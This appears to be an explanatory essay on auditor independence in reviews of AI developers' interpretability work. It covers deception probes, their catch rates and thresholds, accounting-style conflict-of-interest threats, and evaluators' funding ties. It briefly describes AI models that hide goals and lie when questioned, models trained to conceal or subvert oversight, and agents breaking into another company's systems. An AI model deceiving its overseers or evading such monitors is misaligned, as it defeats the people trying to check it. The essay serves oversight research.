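# Auditor Independence in Reviews of AI Developers' Interpretability Work

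## What an interpretability review is and what makes it independent

In an interpretability review, an outside person or body, called the auditor, checks a developer's claims about what happens inside an AI model it built. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. This matters for safety because a model that conceals something can give exactly the same answers as one that does not. If the model is proprietary, nobody outside the developer can repeat the work without permission. Everyone else has to rely on the auditor the developer lets in, and so has reason to ask what ties the two have.

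### What the claims look like

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that change during training. The model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of perhaps several thousand more numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Most interpretability claims are about patterns in these activations.

A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as Paris or flattery. The further the activations extend along it, the more strongly they consider the concept present. Researchers can look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a large set of directions while using only a few at a time. These directions become candidate features, and a person or another model names each one by looking at the texts that activate it. A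 circuit is a group of components, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. They usually test it by switching parts off and checking whether the behaviour changes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "honest" or "deceptive", from activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold.

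*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A reviewer can therefore start by asking whether the developer ran the same method on a randomised network.

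### One claim, from experiment to safety argument

Suppose a developer announces that "this probe catches 95% of deceptive answers". This example is invented, but *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracy above 90% for linear probes on some reasoning models.

To get labeled answers, the developer's researchers choose factual questions that the model normally gets right, then instruct it to answer truthfully in half the runs and deceptively in the other half. They record the activations at one layer, average them over each answer and train a linear probe on part of the data. They set the threshold so that the probe flags only 1% of truthful answers. It flags 950 of the 1,000 deceptive answers they held out for testing.

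The company's published safety report gives the number but leaves out the conditions. It argues that a hidden goal is unlikely because the model denied having one when staff asked, and the probe gave no alarm. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, lays out the structure of such arguments. A conclusion like "there is less than a 5% probability that the model believes it has this goal" depends on the detector's miss rate and on assumptions about how well that rate carries over to real use.

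The arithmetic shows how much rests on the one figure. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has a hidden goal and lies about it, c the probe's catch rate and f its false-alarm rate. If the probe stays silent, the probability becomes

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With p at 20%, c at 95% and f at 1%, the result is about 1.2%, which is below 5%. Lowering c to 73.2% raises the result to 6.3%, so the argument fails.

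That lower catch rate comes from a real case, in which Cooney's team rebuilt a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published in 2025 with a catch rate of at least 96% at 1% false alarms. Cooney's team found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens (word fragments), whereas the method as described averaged the scores over each answer first. Correcting this lowered the catch rate on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The team could find the discrepancy because the original researchers had released their code and used an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

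Even a correctly computed percentage of deceptive cases caught means little without the false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, one probe had an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe caught 56.8% of deceptive cases when its threshold was set to allow 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% when set to allow 1%.

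A probe's accuracy also depends on the kind of lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on instructed lies in four open-weight models. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on instructed lies and 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. They suggest that such a probe may partly detect the instruction to lie, a weakness that the invented probe would share. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a problem with another design, in which researchers fit a probe only where they expect the model to answer truthfully. The true answer and the prescribed answer are then the same in every example, so researchers cannot tell from the data which of them the probe tracks.

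Other results are much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts and tested them on two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. The probe caught 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 3%. Four months earlier, Cooney and colleagues had found that two kinds of probe did far worse on models trained to conceal something than on models merely told to lie. Balanced accuracy, the average of the rates at which a detector catches lies and clears honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one kind and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the other. Because results differ this much, general knowledge of the field cannot establish whether a 95% figure for a particular probe and model is right, and someone has to test that probe on that model.

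The experiment with the two denials also shows why an outsider without the weights cannot do so. Both models produce the same words but differ in their activations, which only someone who can run the weights can record. An outsider can still build a lie detector from text. In tests by Goyal and colleagues, a detector using text and word probabilities from 3,000 transcripts reached an AUROC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 reached using one internal layer and 100 transcripts. But a text detector tests the model and does not check the developer's claim about its probe. To check that claim, an auditor needs the probe, its threshold, the labelled answers and a way to run the model with its internals exposed, all of which the developer controls.

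### Independence, competence and access

An auditor is independent in fact when ties to the developer do not sway its judgement. It is independent in appearance when an informed outsider would see no reason to think that they do. The distinction comes from accounting. The ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, IESBA (2025), requires both of financial auditors and calls the first "independence of mind". It tests the second by imagining a third party who knows enough to follow the work but need not be an accountant. The auditor fails if this person, after weighing all the relevant facts, would be likely to conclude that something had compromised the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism.

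An auditor's impartiality may not match how independent they appear. An auditor who owns shares in a developer may still report that a probe failed, and one with no visible tie may soften a finding out of admiration for the people who built the probe. Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so rules mostly restrict the ties that outsiders can observe, in the hope that judgement improves too.

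Independence is also separate from competence and access. A statistician with no links to the industry and no access to the weights is independent but cannot check the 95%. The developer's own interpretability team has the skill and access but is not independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as different requirements, and its independence requirement rules out holding equity in the company under evaluation.

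Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade independence instead of treating it as present or absent. Their scale for who controls the auditor runs from 0, for self-review, to 3, for an auditor that has enforceable access rights and is appointed and paid by a party other than the audited company. A separate firm paid by the audited company scores 2, and they describe this as the usual arrangement in third-party algorithmic audits. They separately grade whether the company could have altered the evidence. If a developer recorded activations itself and then handed them over, the auditor would have deep access but weak evidence. Another scale covers shared technology, because an auditor that relies on AI tools from the same model family as the model it examines may have the same blind spots.

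Restricted access can undermine a review regardless of the auditor's ties to the developer. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues recount that the parties had agreed on seven questions beforehand, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report.

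### Capture, bribery and honest error

Capture is an auditor's gradual drift towards serving the interests of the body it checks. It differs from bribery and honest error, though any of the three could lead the auditor of the invented probe to approve a faulty threshold. In bribery, the auditor takes money to approve it, and both sides know about the deal. In honest error, the auditor runs out of time and misses the fault. Over many reviews, such errors should hurt developers about as often as they help them. In capture, the auditor notices something odd but accepts the developer's explanation, because a year of working together has made the team's outlook seem natural. There is no deal, and the auditor may believe every word of the report, but the mistakes tend to favour the developer. This bias will rarely be visible in one report, though it might be in a long series.

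In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls seating auditors among a developer's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". IESBA allows for the same mechanism in its code for accountants, warning that bias can be unconscious, such as the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports an existing belief.

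### The five threats and the three ties

IESBA sorts the pressures on an accountant's judgement into five threats, all of which have counterparts in interpretability. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), illustrates three of them with a manufacturer whose bank transfers look suspicious. The audit firm's consultants advised on the manufacturer's expansion (self-review), the firm has agreed to help defend the manufacturer in court (advocacy), and the manufacturer's chief executive threatens to dismiss the firm if it spends longer on the overseas transactions (intimidation).

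| Threat | What happens | Interpretability example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest influences judgement | The auditor owns shares that would lose value if it reported that the deception probe fails |
| Self-review | The auditor relies on its own earlier work without judging it properly | The auditor built the developer's sparse autoencoder and now assesses whether its features are real |
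| Advocacy | The auditor promotes the client's position until its objectivity suffers | The auditor told legislators, on the developer's behalf, that the probe works, and then reviews it |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic | The lead reviewer spent years on the developer's interpretability team |
| Intimidation | Actual or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively | The developer hints that it will withdraw access if the auditor publishes a lower catch rate |

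A threat to independence is a reason to act, even though it does not prove bias. An accountant who judges the threat too serious must remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it, or decline the work. Some threats have no adequate safeguard. IFAC notes, for example, that the standards forbid auditors to hold any financial interest in an audit client.

Threats to an auditor's independence from an AI developer arise mainly from three ties: money, people and future access. Money includes fees, grants, shares and paid work besides the audit. Ties through people include former colleagues or co-authors at the developer and the prospect of a job there. The third tie, the auditor's need for the developer to grant access again, has no close match in finance. An accountant who loses a client can apply the same skills to another company's books, but an interpretability auditor who loses a developer's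 permission can no longer study its model, and few other companies have a comparable one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, so an auditor may have two of these ties to the same company.

### How far evidence from finance carries over

Outside review of interpretability work with privileged access was still rare in late 2026. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of ordinary users, and very few could examine model internals. Assessments concentrated on what models can do and how they tend to behave. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Access then widened. According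 to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had already reviewed several of its Risk Reports, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire. This record is too short to show how ties to developers affect an interpretability auditor's findings.

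Much of the evidence must therefore come from other fields, above all financial auditing, where outsiders have long examined confidential records for a fee. Brundage and colleagues draw on both its norms on conflicts of interest and its failures, including Enron and Wirecard.

Interpretability lacks finance's settled standards for a correct account, and this is the greatest limit of the comparison. Accounting rules specify when a company may record a sale as revenue. If it records the sale too early, a second auditor can show the mistake from the same documents, and researchers can later count corrected accounts and check which auditors approved them. Interpretability has no equivalent rule for when a direction in a model's activations counts as a deception feature. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack even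 the examples they would need, which are cases they can confidently label deceptive or honest. A model that lies on instruction may only be playing a role, one that gives false answers after a trigger phrase may be reacting by reflex, and a prompt meant to induce a lie may instead change what the model believes. Reporting for NPR, Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found questions about the state of the science as well as about independence.

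We therefore can't use the percentage by which a rule reduced misstated accounts in finance to predict how much a similar rule would reduce misjudged probes. Ties to the developer could bias auditors even more in interpretability, because unclear evidence leaves more to their judgement and no later correction exposes their mistakes, as corrected accounts can in finance, but nobody has measured this. There is also less to compare, since finance has thousands of companies with yearly accounts, while there are only a handful of leading AI developers and their models change within months.

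A reviewer can partly make up for the lack of agreed tests by choosing specific claims to check. For example, there is no agreed way to test whether a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers. But two auditors with the same access can separately compute whether it flagged 950 of a given set of 1,000 lies the model was instructed to tell, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on a given set of honest answers, and then compare their results.

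## How dependence on a developer can change an auditor's findings

Suppose an auditor re-runs the hypothetical deception probe and finds that it catches 73% of deceptive answers, not the 95% the developer announced. Dependence on the developer can keep that figure out of the report in two ways. The auditor may consider what it would lose by reporting the figure and decide to leave it out. Or, without noticing, the auditor may find the developer's reasons for discounting the figure more convincing than someone with no ties to the developer would. The choice of safeguard depends on which problem it is meant to address, because a heavy penalty for hiding faults will not deter an auditor who sincerely sees none.

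### The price of candour

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a fault in the client's accounting and report it. An auditor who finds a faulty threshold nine times in ten, but reports it only half the times they find it, has a quality of 45%, which is lower than the 60% of a less skilled auditor who finds it six times in ten and always reports it.

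The threat to reporting comes from the quasi-rent, which is the amount by which an auditor expects a client's future fees to exceed the costs it would avoid by losing that client. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises DeAngelo's explanation of quasi-rents. An audit gets cheaper as the auditor learns how the client works. Firms competing for a new client expect these savings, so they bid less than the first year will cost them, a practice called low-balling. The winner recovers its loss in later years, when fees exceed avoidable costs. It may earn no more than a normal return over the whole relationship, but if the client leaves early, it loses the profitable years. The client can therefore put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave.

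An auditor's other clients, by contrast, give it a reason to report faults. If they learn that it hid a fault for one client, they may leave because its approval is no longer worth paying for. DeAngelo treated the quasi-rents from all these clients as a kind of bond that the auditor forfeits if it cheats, and concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent.

One inequality captures the trade-off. Suppose the auditor has already found a fault. Let Q be the quasi-rent from this client and s the chance of losing the client even if the auditor keeps quiet. Candour adds t to that chance. If the auditor suppresses the fault, someone discovers this with probability d, and the auditor then loses L in other business, legal costs and reputation. The expected payoffs are

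- candour: (1 − s − t) × Q
- suppression: (1 − s) × Q − d × L.

Candour pays at least as well when the first is no smaller than the second. The terms in s cancel, which leaves

d × L ≥ t × Q.

If an auditor expects to earn $1m a year above its avoidable costs for four more years, Q is $4m, ignoring interest. If t is 0.3 and d is 0.1, candour has an expected cost of 0.3 × $4m = $1.2m. Suppression has a higher expected cost, $2m, if the auditor has $20m to lose, but a lower one, $0.5m, if it has only $5m to lose. The two expected costs are equal when L is $12m.

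Candour is likely to pay less often for interpretability auditors than for large accounting firms. There are so few leading developers that an auditor has few other clients to lose. The chance of discovery is probably low as well. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model evaluations, partly because AI developers' claims are so costly to verify. If d falls from 0.1 to 0.02 in the example, the auditor needs $60m at stake before candour pays. Publishing code raises d, because outsiders can then find faults, as Cooney's team did. So does a back-check, in which someone else repeats the measurement unannounced.

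### When access takes the place of a fee

A nonprofit auditor that takes no money from a developer can still have a large Q. Access to the developer's model may allow the nonprofit to publish research nobody else can do, recruit people who want to work on the strongest systems, and persuade donors that the nonprofit matters. Its directors could estimate the value of this access by asking how large a grant they would give up to keep it. If the answer is $4m, the nonprofit is in the same position as the firm in the example.

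L also changes for a nonprofit, which may have no paying clients to lose but can lose donors, staff and the trust of governments. This risk may make it more candid, depending on whether those donors, staff and governments would learn that it had suppressed a finding, and whether they would mind that more than the loss of access. A donor who funds an organisation for its access may want to avoid a confrontation as much as the developer does.

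### What the calculation leaves out

Simunic and Stein raised two objections to DeAngelo's account. They said nobody had demonstrated that auditing has a significant learning curve, which the explanation of low-balling depends on. They also found the connection between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a fault "very vague". The inequality avoids this second problem only because it starts after the auditor has discovered a fault. In practice, an auditor who wants to avoid an awkward conversation can look less hard and find no fault to suppress.

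It also treats reporting as a choice between two options, but an auditor can mention the lower catch rate in an appendix or call it "preliminary". Softer wording reduces both t and d. And it assumes a single decision-maker, but in an accounting firm a local partner may gain most from keeping the client while the whole firm bears the damage to its reputation. Other clients might also respond to candour by avoiding an auditor known for reporting bad news, the opposite of what DeAngelo supposed.

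A developer may also pick an auditor who already thinks well of its methods, and then it doesn't need to apply pressure to get a favourable review. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that the more strongly they opposed the death penalty, the more willing they were to do evaluations for the defence in capital cases, and the more likely they were to refuse such cases altogether. The experts who remain available to the prosecution may therefore differ from the profession as a whole before anyone has paid them.

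### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Accounting firms have long argued that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any client. The best evidence for this among large firms comes from Francis (2000), who sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a study written with Kenneth Reynolds while the SEC was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients. They looked at local offices because dependence is visible there. The largest client of each of the Big Five accounting firms made up less than 0.2% of the firm's audited sales, but the average client made up about 8% of the audited sales of its local office.

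The sample covered 6,747 US companies and 499 offices in the 1996 fiscal year. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative operating cash flow, auditors issued 224 going-concern reports, which warn that a company may not survive the next year. The clients that mattered most to an office received more of these warnings than otherwise similar companies, whereas they should have received fewer if dependence made auditors lenient. They also had smaller accruals, the accounting entries for income and costs not yet settled in cash, which managers can use to make results look better.

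This is good evidence against the idea that dependence always leads to leniency, but it fits the inequality. A large client raises both Q and L, but it raises L more. Reynolds and Francis calculated that a lawsuit over a 10% fall in the value of General Motors would exceed the yearly worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. A missing warning is also easy to discover, since the company's bankruptcy is public. It is unclear who could sue an interpretability auditor over a misjudged probe, or what event would reveal the mistake.

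The study has other limits. It left out smaller accounting firms, where, by DeAngelo's argument, there should be the most trouble, and it estimated each client's importance from sales because it had no data on fees. Its data predate the collapse of Enron and of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five firms. Francis also held a professorship named after KPMG, another of the five.

### Bias that the auditor does not notice

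Both sides of that debate assume that auditors know when they are being lenient. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them, which they called moral seduction.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested the idea in three experiments. The first involved 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those told the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the others, a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. Their own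 valuations also favoured the company, but this difference was not statistically significant.

No money changed hands and nobody met a client, so the result shows how little it takes to move a professional's judgement. The participants also had reasons to be strict. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice. Some auditors worked out the right accounting themselves before judging the company's version and others did so afterwards, but the order made no significant difference, which is discouraging for anyone designing a review.

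For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, and put them in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone received the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their side, then privately gave the experimenter a valuation. They were told to be as impartial as possible and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3m of a valuation by a panel of professors, so bias at that stage could only cost them money. The professors had valued the company at $14m. Sellers' agents still gave an average of $17.6m and buyers' agents $9.8m, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations.

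Some agents received a fixed fee, some shared in their principal's result and some could win future business from the principal. Private valuations did not differ significantly between these groups, though with about nine agents for each combination of side and payment, only a large difference would have shown. The prospect of future business did affect the advice. Agents who could win future business endorsed their principal's valuation unchanged only 17% of the time, against about half for the rest. Most of them suggested changes, and two thirds of the changes pushed the valuation further in the principal's favour.

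In the third experiment, every agent received a fixed $9, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their principals. Sellers' agents valued the company at $16.5m and buyers' agents at $11.3m, a gap of about one standard deviation. Agents who spent a few minutes getting acquainted with their principal leaned towards that principal's side by $3.5m on average, compared with $1.4m for agents who never met theirs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

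"Unconscious" is slightly too strong a word for this bias, because agents in the second experiment admitted to some of it when asked, rating it 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But they greatly underestimated its size. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by $0.13m, when it was $4.2m below the panel's. In the third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5m of the panel's, and 25% were right.

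The larger effects come from people whose job was to take a side. That role is closer to the advocacy threat in the accountants' code than to an ordinary audit. The experiment with real auditors is the better guide to ordinary audits, and its effect was about a third as large. For interpretability, a more worrying case is an evaluator who helps a developer present a safety method and later has to judge it.

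### Forensic experts with the same files

Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) ran a more realistic experiment. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for assessing sex offenders. In return, the experts agreed to come back weeks later and score case files for what they believed was a real legal consultation. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 signed up and 108 returned. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives the number tested as 99.

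Each expert earned $400 and spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who claimed to represent the prosecution when meeting half of them and the defence when meeting the rest. The lawyer made mildly partisan remarks and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, hinted at more paid work. Both groups reviewed the same files. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that the result cannot be due to lawyers choosing sympathetic experts, because the researchers assigned the sides at random.

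One of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), asks the expert to judge traits such as lack of remorse. The other, the Static-99R, mostly adds up recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave higher scores on both, but the gap was larger on the tool that needs more judgement:

| Tool | Judgement needed | Gap between the two sides |
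|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | More | 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations where significant |
| Static-99R | Less | 0.14 to 0.42 standard deviations, not statistically significant |

On the PCL-R, the average gap was about three points. In court, one expert from each side testifies. According to Pacific Standard, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of all possible such pairings. Ordinary measurement error should produce that result less than 3% of the time. In research settings, two experts score the same person within two points of each other 92% of the time.

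Murrie says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed bias. When the researchers sent participants their scores, most thought other people were the biased ones. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Asking auditors whether a tie to a developer has affected their judgement is therefore unlikely to tell us much.

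The two tools differ in more than the amount of judgement they require, so the comparison does not prove that discretion caused the larger gap. But Short describes another experiment that points to the same explanation. Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter randomly assigned 25 experts to the prosecution or the defence and had them assess a police interview with a child. The experts favoured their own side most clearly when the interview was not blatantly flawed.

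### Whether professional norms help

Forensic experts and accountants both have a duty to be impartial, yet both groups favoured the side that had hired them. The bias might be worse without that duty. In the first of the 2010 experiments, auditors rejected most of the doubtful accounting they saw, even when they were working for the company. Still, there is little direct evidence that reminding people of their duty helps. Short gave 38 participants material from a defence lawyer and told some of them about an expert witness's duties. The information did not reduce bias, although a sample that small could easily miss a modest benefit.

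Stricter working methods have had mixed results. Since 1999 German courts have required experts who assess a witness's credibility to test other explanations for an allegation before they accept it. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave one such case to 159 psychologists and psychology students, telling each that the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court had retained them. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the witness than those working for the alleged victim's side. Half the participants also compared the explanations in a structured table, which made no significant difference to either result.

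Two auditors could report the same catch rate for a probe even if one describes the cases it missed in three pages and the other in a footnote. A reader who compares only their conclusions would see no sign of bias.

Auditors can also be partial to a method rather than a client. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* pooled 240 trials and found that the odds ratio in favour of a therapy was 1.31 times as large when the experimenters believed in it (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). An auditor who has spent years on sparse autoencoders may be generous to a developer who uses them, even without any tie to that developer, and one who has built a reputation on debunking probes may be too harsh on a developer who relies on them.

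### Where an interpretability auditor has discretion

These experiments studied accountants, forensic experts and people playing business roles, not interpretability auditors. It is reasonable to infer that dependence would bias interpretability auditors in the same way, because their work relies heavily on judgement and the bias seems to grow as more is left to judgement. A fairly simple experiment could test this directly by giving interpretability researchers the same probe results, telling half that the developer hired them and half that a regulator did, and comparing their reports.

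If the inference holds, the decisions to watch are those that two competent auditors could make differently. The parties can settle several of these decisions before anyone sees a result.

| Decision | A choice that favours the developer | Can the parties fix it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a feature | Accepting the developer's label despite texts that do not fit | Partly: they can fix the test, but some labels will remain debatable |
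| Choosing examples | Testing only the kind of lie used in training | Mostly: they can fix the kinds of lie and draw cases at random |
| Choosing baselines | Comparing the probe only with guessing | Yes |
| Setting the threshold | Picking the false-alarm rate at which the probe does best | Yes |
| Judging a failed replication | Blaming the auditor's set-up | Partly: they can fix the margin, but not foresee every excuse |

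Suppose a developer labels a feature "flattery". Of the 20 texts that activate it most, 14 contain flattery and six contain sincere praise. A friendly auditor treats the six as noise, while a stricter one concludes that the feature responds to praise in general and cannot tell flattery from sincere praise. The parties can agree beforehand on a test and a pass mark. In the test, a third person is given only the label and predicts which of 100 new texts will activate the feature. If "flattery" and "praise" both pass, someone must still choose between the two labels.

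**Examples and baselines.** The choice of examples can decide the outcome, because a probe trained on one kind of lie may miss others. An agreed list of lies to test prevents an auditor from quietly leaving out the hard ones, but it should be a minimum, since a good auditor will think of new tests after seeing the model. Baselines are easier to agree on, and the parties can require the auditor to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights and compare the probe with a detector that uses only the text. If that detector does nearly as well, the probe's score is weak evidence that the developer has found anything inside the model.

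The threshold is the easiest decision to settle and one of the most consequential, since a small change in the permitted false-alarm rate can greatly change the catch rate, as it did in *AgentDecept*. An agreement should also specify how to combine the scores of individual tokens, which caused the error that Cooney's team found.

**Failed replications.** Suppose a developer's probe caught 950 of 1,000 lies, and the auditor, using 1,000 new lies of the same kind, catches 910. If the cases are independent and the true rate is the same, chance should produce a gap of more than about two percentage points only one time in twenty. The parties could therefore agree in advance to count anything below 93% as a failure to reproduce the claim. The developer may then object, perhaps correctly, that the auditor used the wrong layer or unusual prompts. Having the developer approve the auditor's code before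 the run prevents many of these objections. The auditor must judge whether the remaining explanations are good enough, and a wish to stay on good terms with the developer can most affect the findings at this stage.

Agreeing on decisions before the audit should leave less to unconscious judgement and make deliberate leniency easier to spot, because anyone can compare the report with the agreement. It does not remove the problem, since the developer also has a say in the agreement. An auditor anxious to keep its access may accept a lower pass mark than it would otherwise choose, such as 85%, even if it then applies that mark honestly.

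## Checking where the auditor's money comes from

Anyone arranging an interpretability review can ask for the auditor's accounts and use them to estimate what the auditor would lose by reporting that a developer's probe catches 73% of deceptive answers rather than 95%. The accounts alone are not enough, because they may omit free computing time and won't show a possible future sale of the auditor's business.

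### Listing the money

The list should cover the last three financial years and the year ahead. Each entry needs the provider's name, the amount, the end date and the name of anyone who could end the support early.

| Source | Records to ask for | What the developer could withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Contracts and invoices | Future work |
| Grants | Grant agreements, including those with foundations that the developer or its staff fund | The renewal |
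| Free compute | Usage logs, priced at the public rate | All of it, often at short notice |
| Investors | Shareholder register, board seats and voting rights | Its part in the next funding round |
| Product sales | Revenue by customer | Its subscription, and its name as a reference for other customers |
| Possible buyers | Offers and talks, including those that came to nothing | A future offer |

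The reviewer then adds up the last column for each developer. An unconditional grant that the auditor has already spent gives the donor less influence over the auditor than a smaller grant due for renewal next month.

Free compute is easy to overlook. Suppose an auditor has a cash income of $10m, none of it from developers, and one developer also gives it model use that would cost $2m at public prices. Counting the gift as income, the auditor's fee dependence on that developer is 2/12, or about 17%. The relevant figure is what the auditor would have to pay to replace the gift, which may be far more than it costs the developer to provide. How the auditor uses the compute also matters. If it uses the compute only to test that developer's model, losing it is mainly a loss of access, but if it also runs its other research on the compute, the developer is in effect giving it a general grant.

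Public records cover only part of an auditor's funding. U.S. nonprofits file a yearly tax return, Form 990, which anyone can read, but the public copy usually leaves out donors' names.

### METR, Apollo Research and Transluce

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to compensate all its outside assessors, in cash or through subsidies such as credits for using its models, and that some decline. It also says that payment never depends on the results. That rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but it leaves open whether an assessor would lose future contracts, the source of the quasi-rent, after an unfavorable one.

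METR is the most explicit of the three about refusing money. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its income comes mostly from philanthropy, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of about $71m in six months, so no single evaluation fee is likely to matter much to it. But METR also uses "significant free tokens" for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so at least some of this support resembles a general grant. A reviewer should ask which companies provide the tokens, what they would cost, and how METR would work without them.

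A clean funding record does not prove that an auditor is independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent of Anthropic. The argument is based largely on social ties and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement, neither of which would appear on a list of METR's income.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot assessing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff will accept payment, while OpenAI will cover compute and provide devices and workspace. These are costs of working on OpenAI's premises, and Transluce gains little from them after the pilot. The larger incentive may be the broader assessment that both sides intend to begin in early 2027.

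Transluce also builds tools for studying AI behaviour, and says on a fundraising page that developers have used its systems to align models such as Anthropic's Claude 4. If Transluce later reviewed Anthropic's claims about such a model, it could be judging the results of its own tools. Anyone checking its independence would need to know whether Anthropic paid for the tools and how much Transluce staff helped.

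Apollo Research has done several kinds of work that would be listed separately in its accounts. In an early description of its activities, Apollo says that the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, contracted it to develop deception evaluations, and that it had tested an OpenAI service before release and consulted for AI labs. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to work inside OpenAI for four months, building on joint research that stress-tested OpenAI's training against scheming. Apollo also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Before relying on Apollo's findings, a reader should establish whether OpenAI pays for the pilot, which developers buy Watcher, and whether Apollo has investors who expect a return. The reader should also consider the joint research, because one of the pilot's questions is whether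 training encourages models to subvert oversight.

### Goodfire's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire sells a platform for examining and changing what happens inside AI models. It has financial ties to one leading developer and a working relationship with another.

Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in a $50m round led by Menlo Ventures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability research "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150m at a valuation of $1.25bn. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* does not name Anthropic in its list of investors, though the list ends with "and others". A reviewer would need to ask how large Anthropic's stake is now and whether it carries a board seat, a veto or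 a right to see information.

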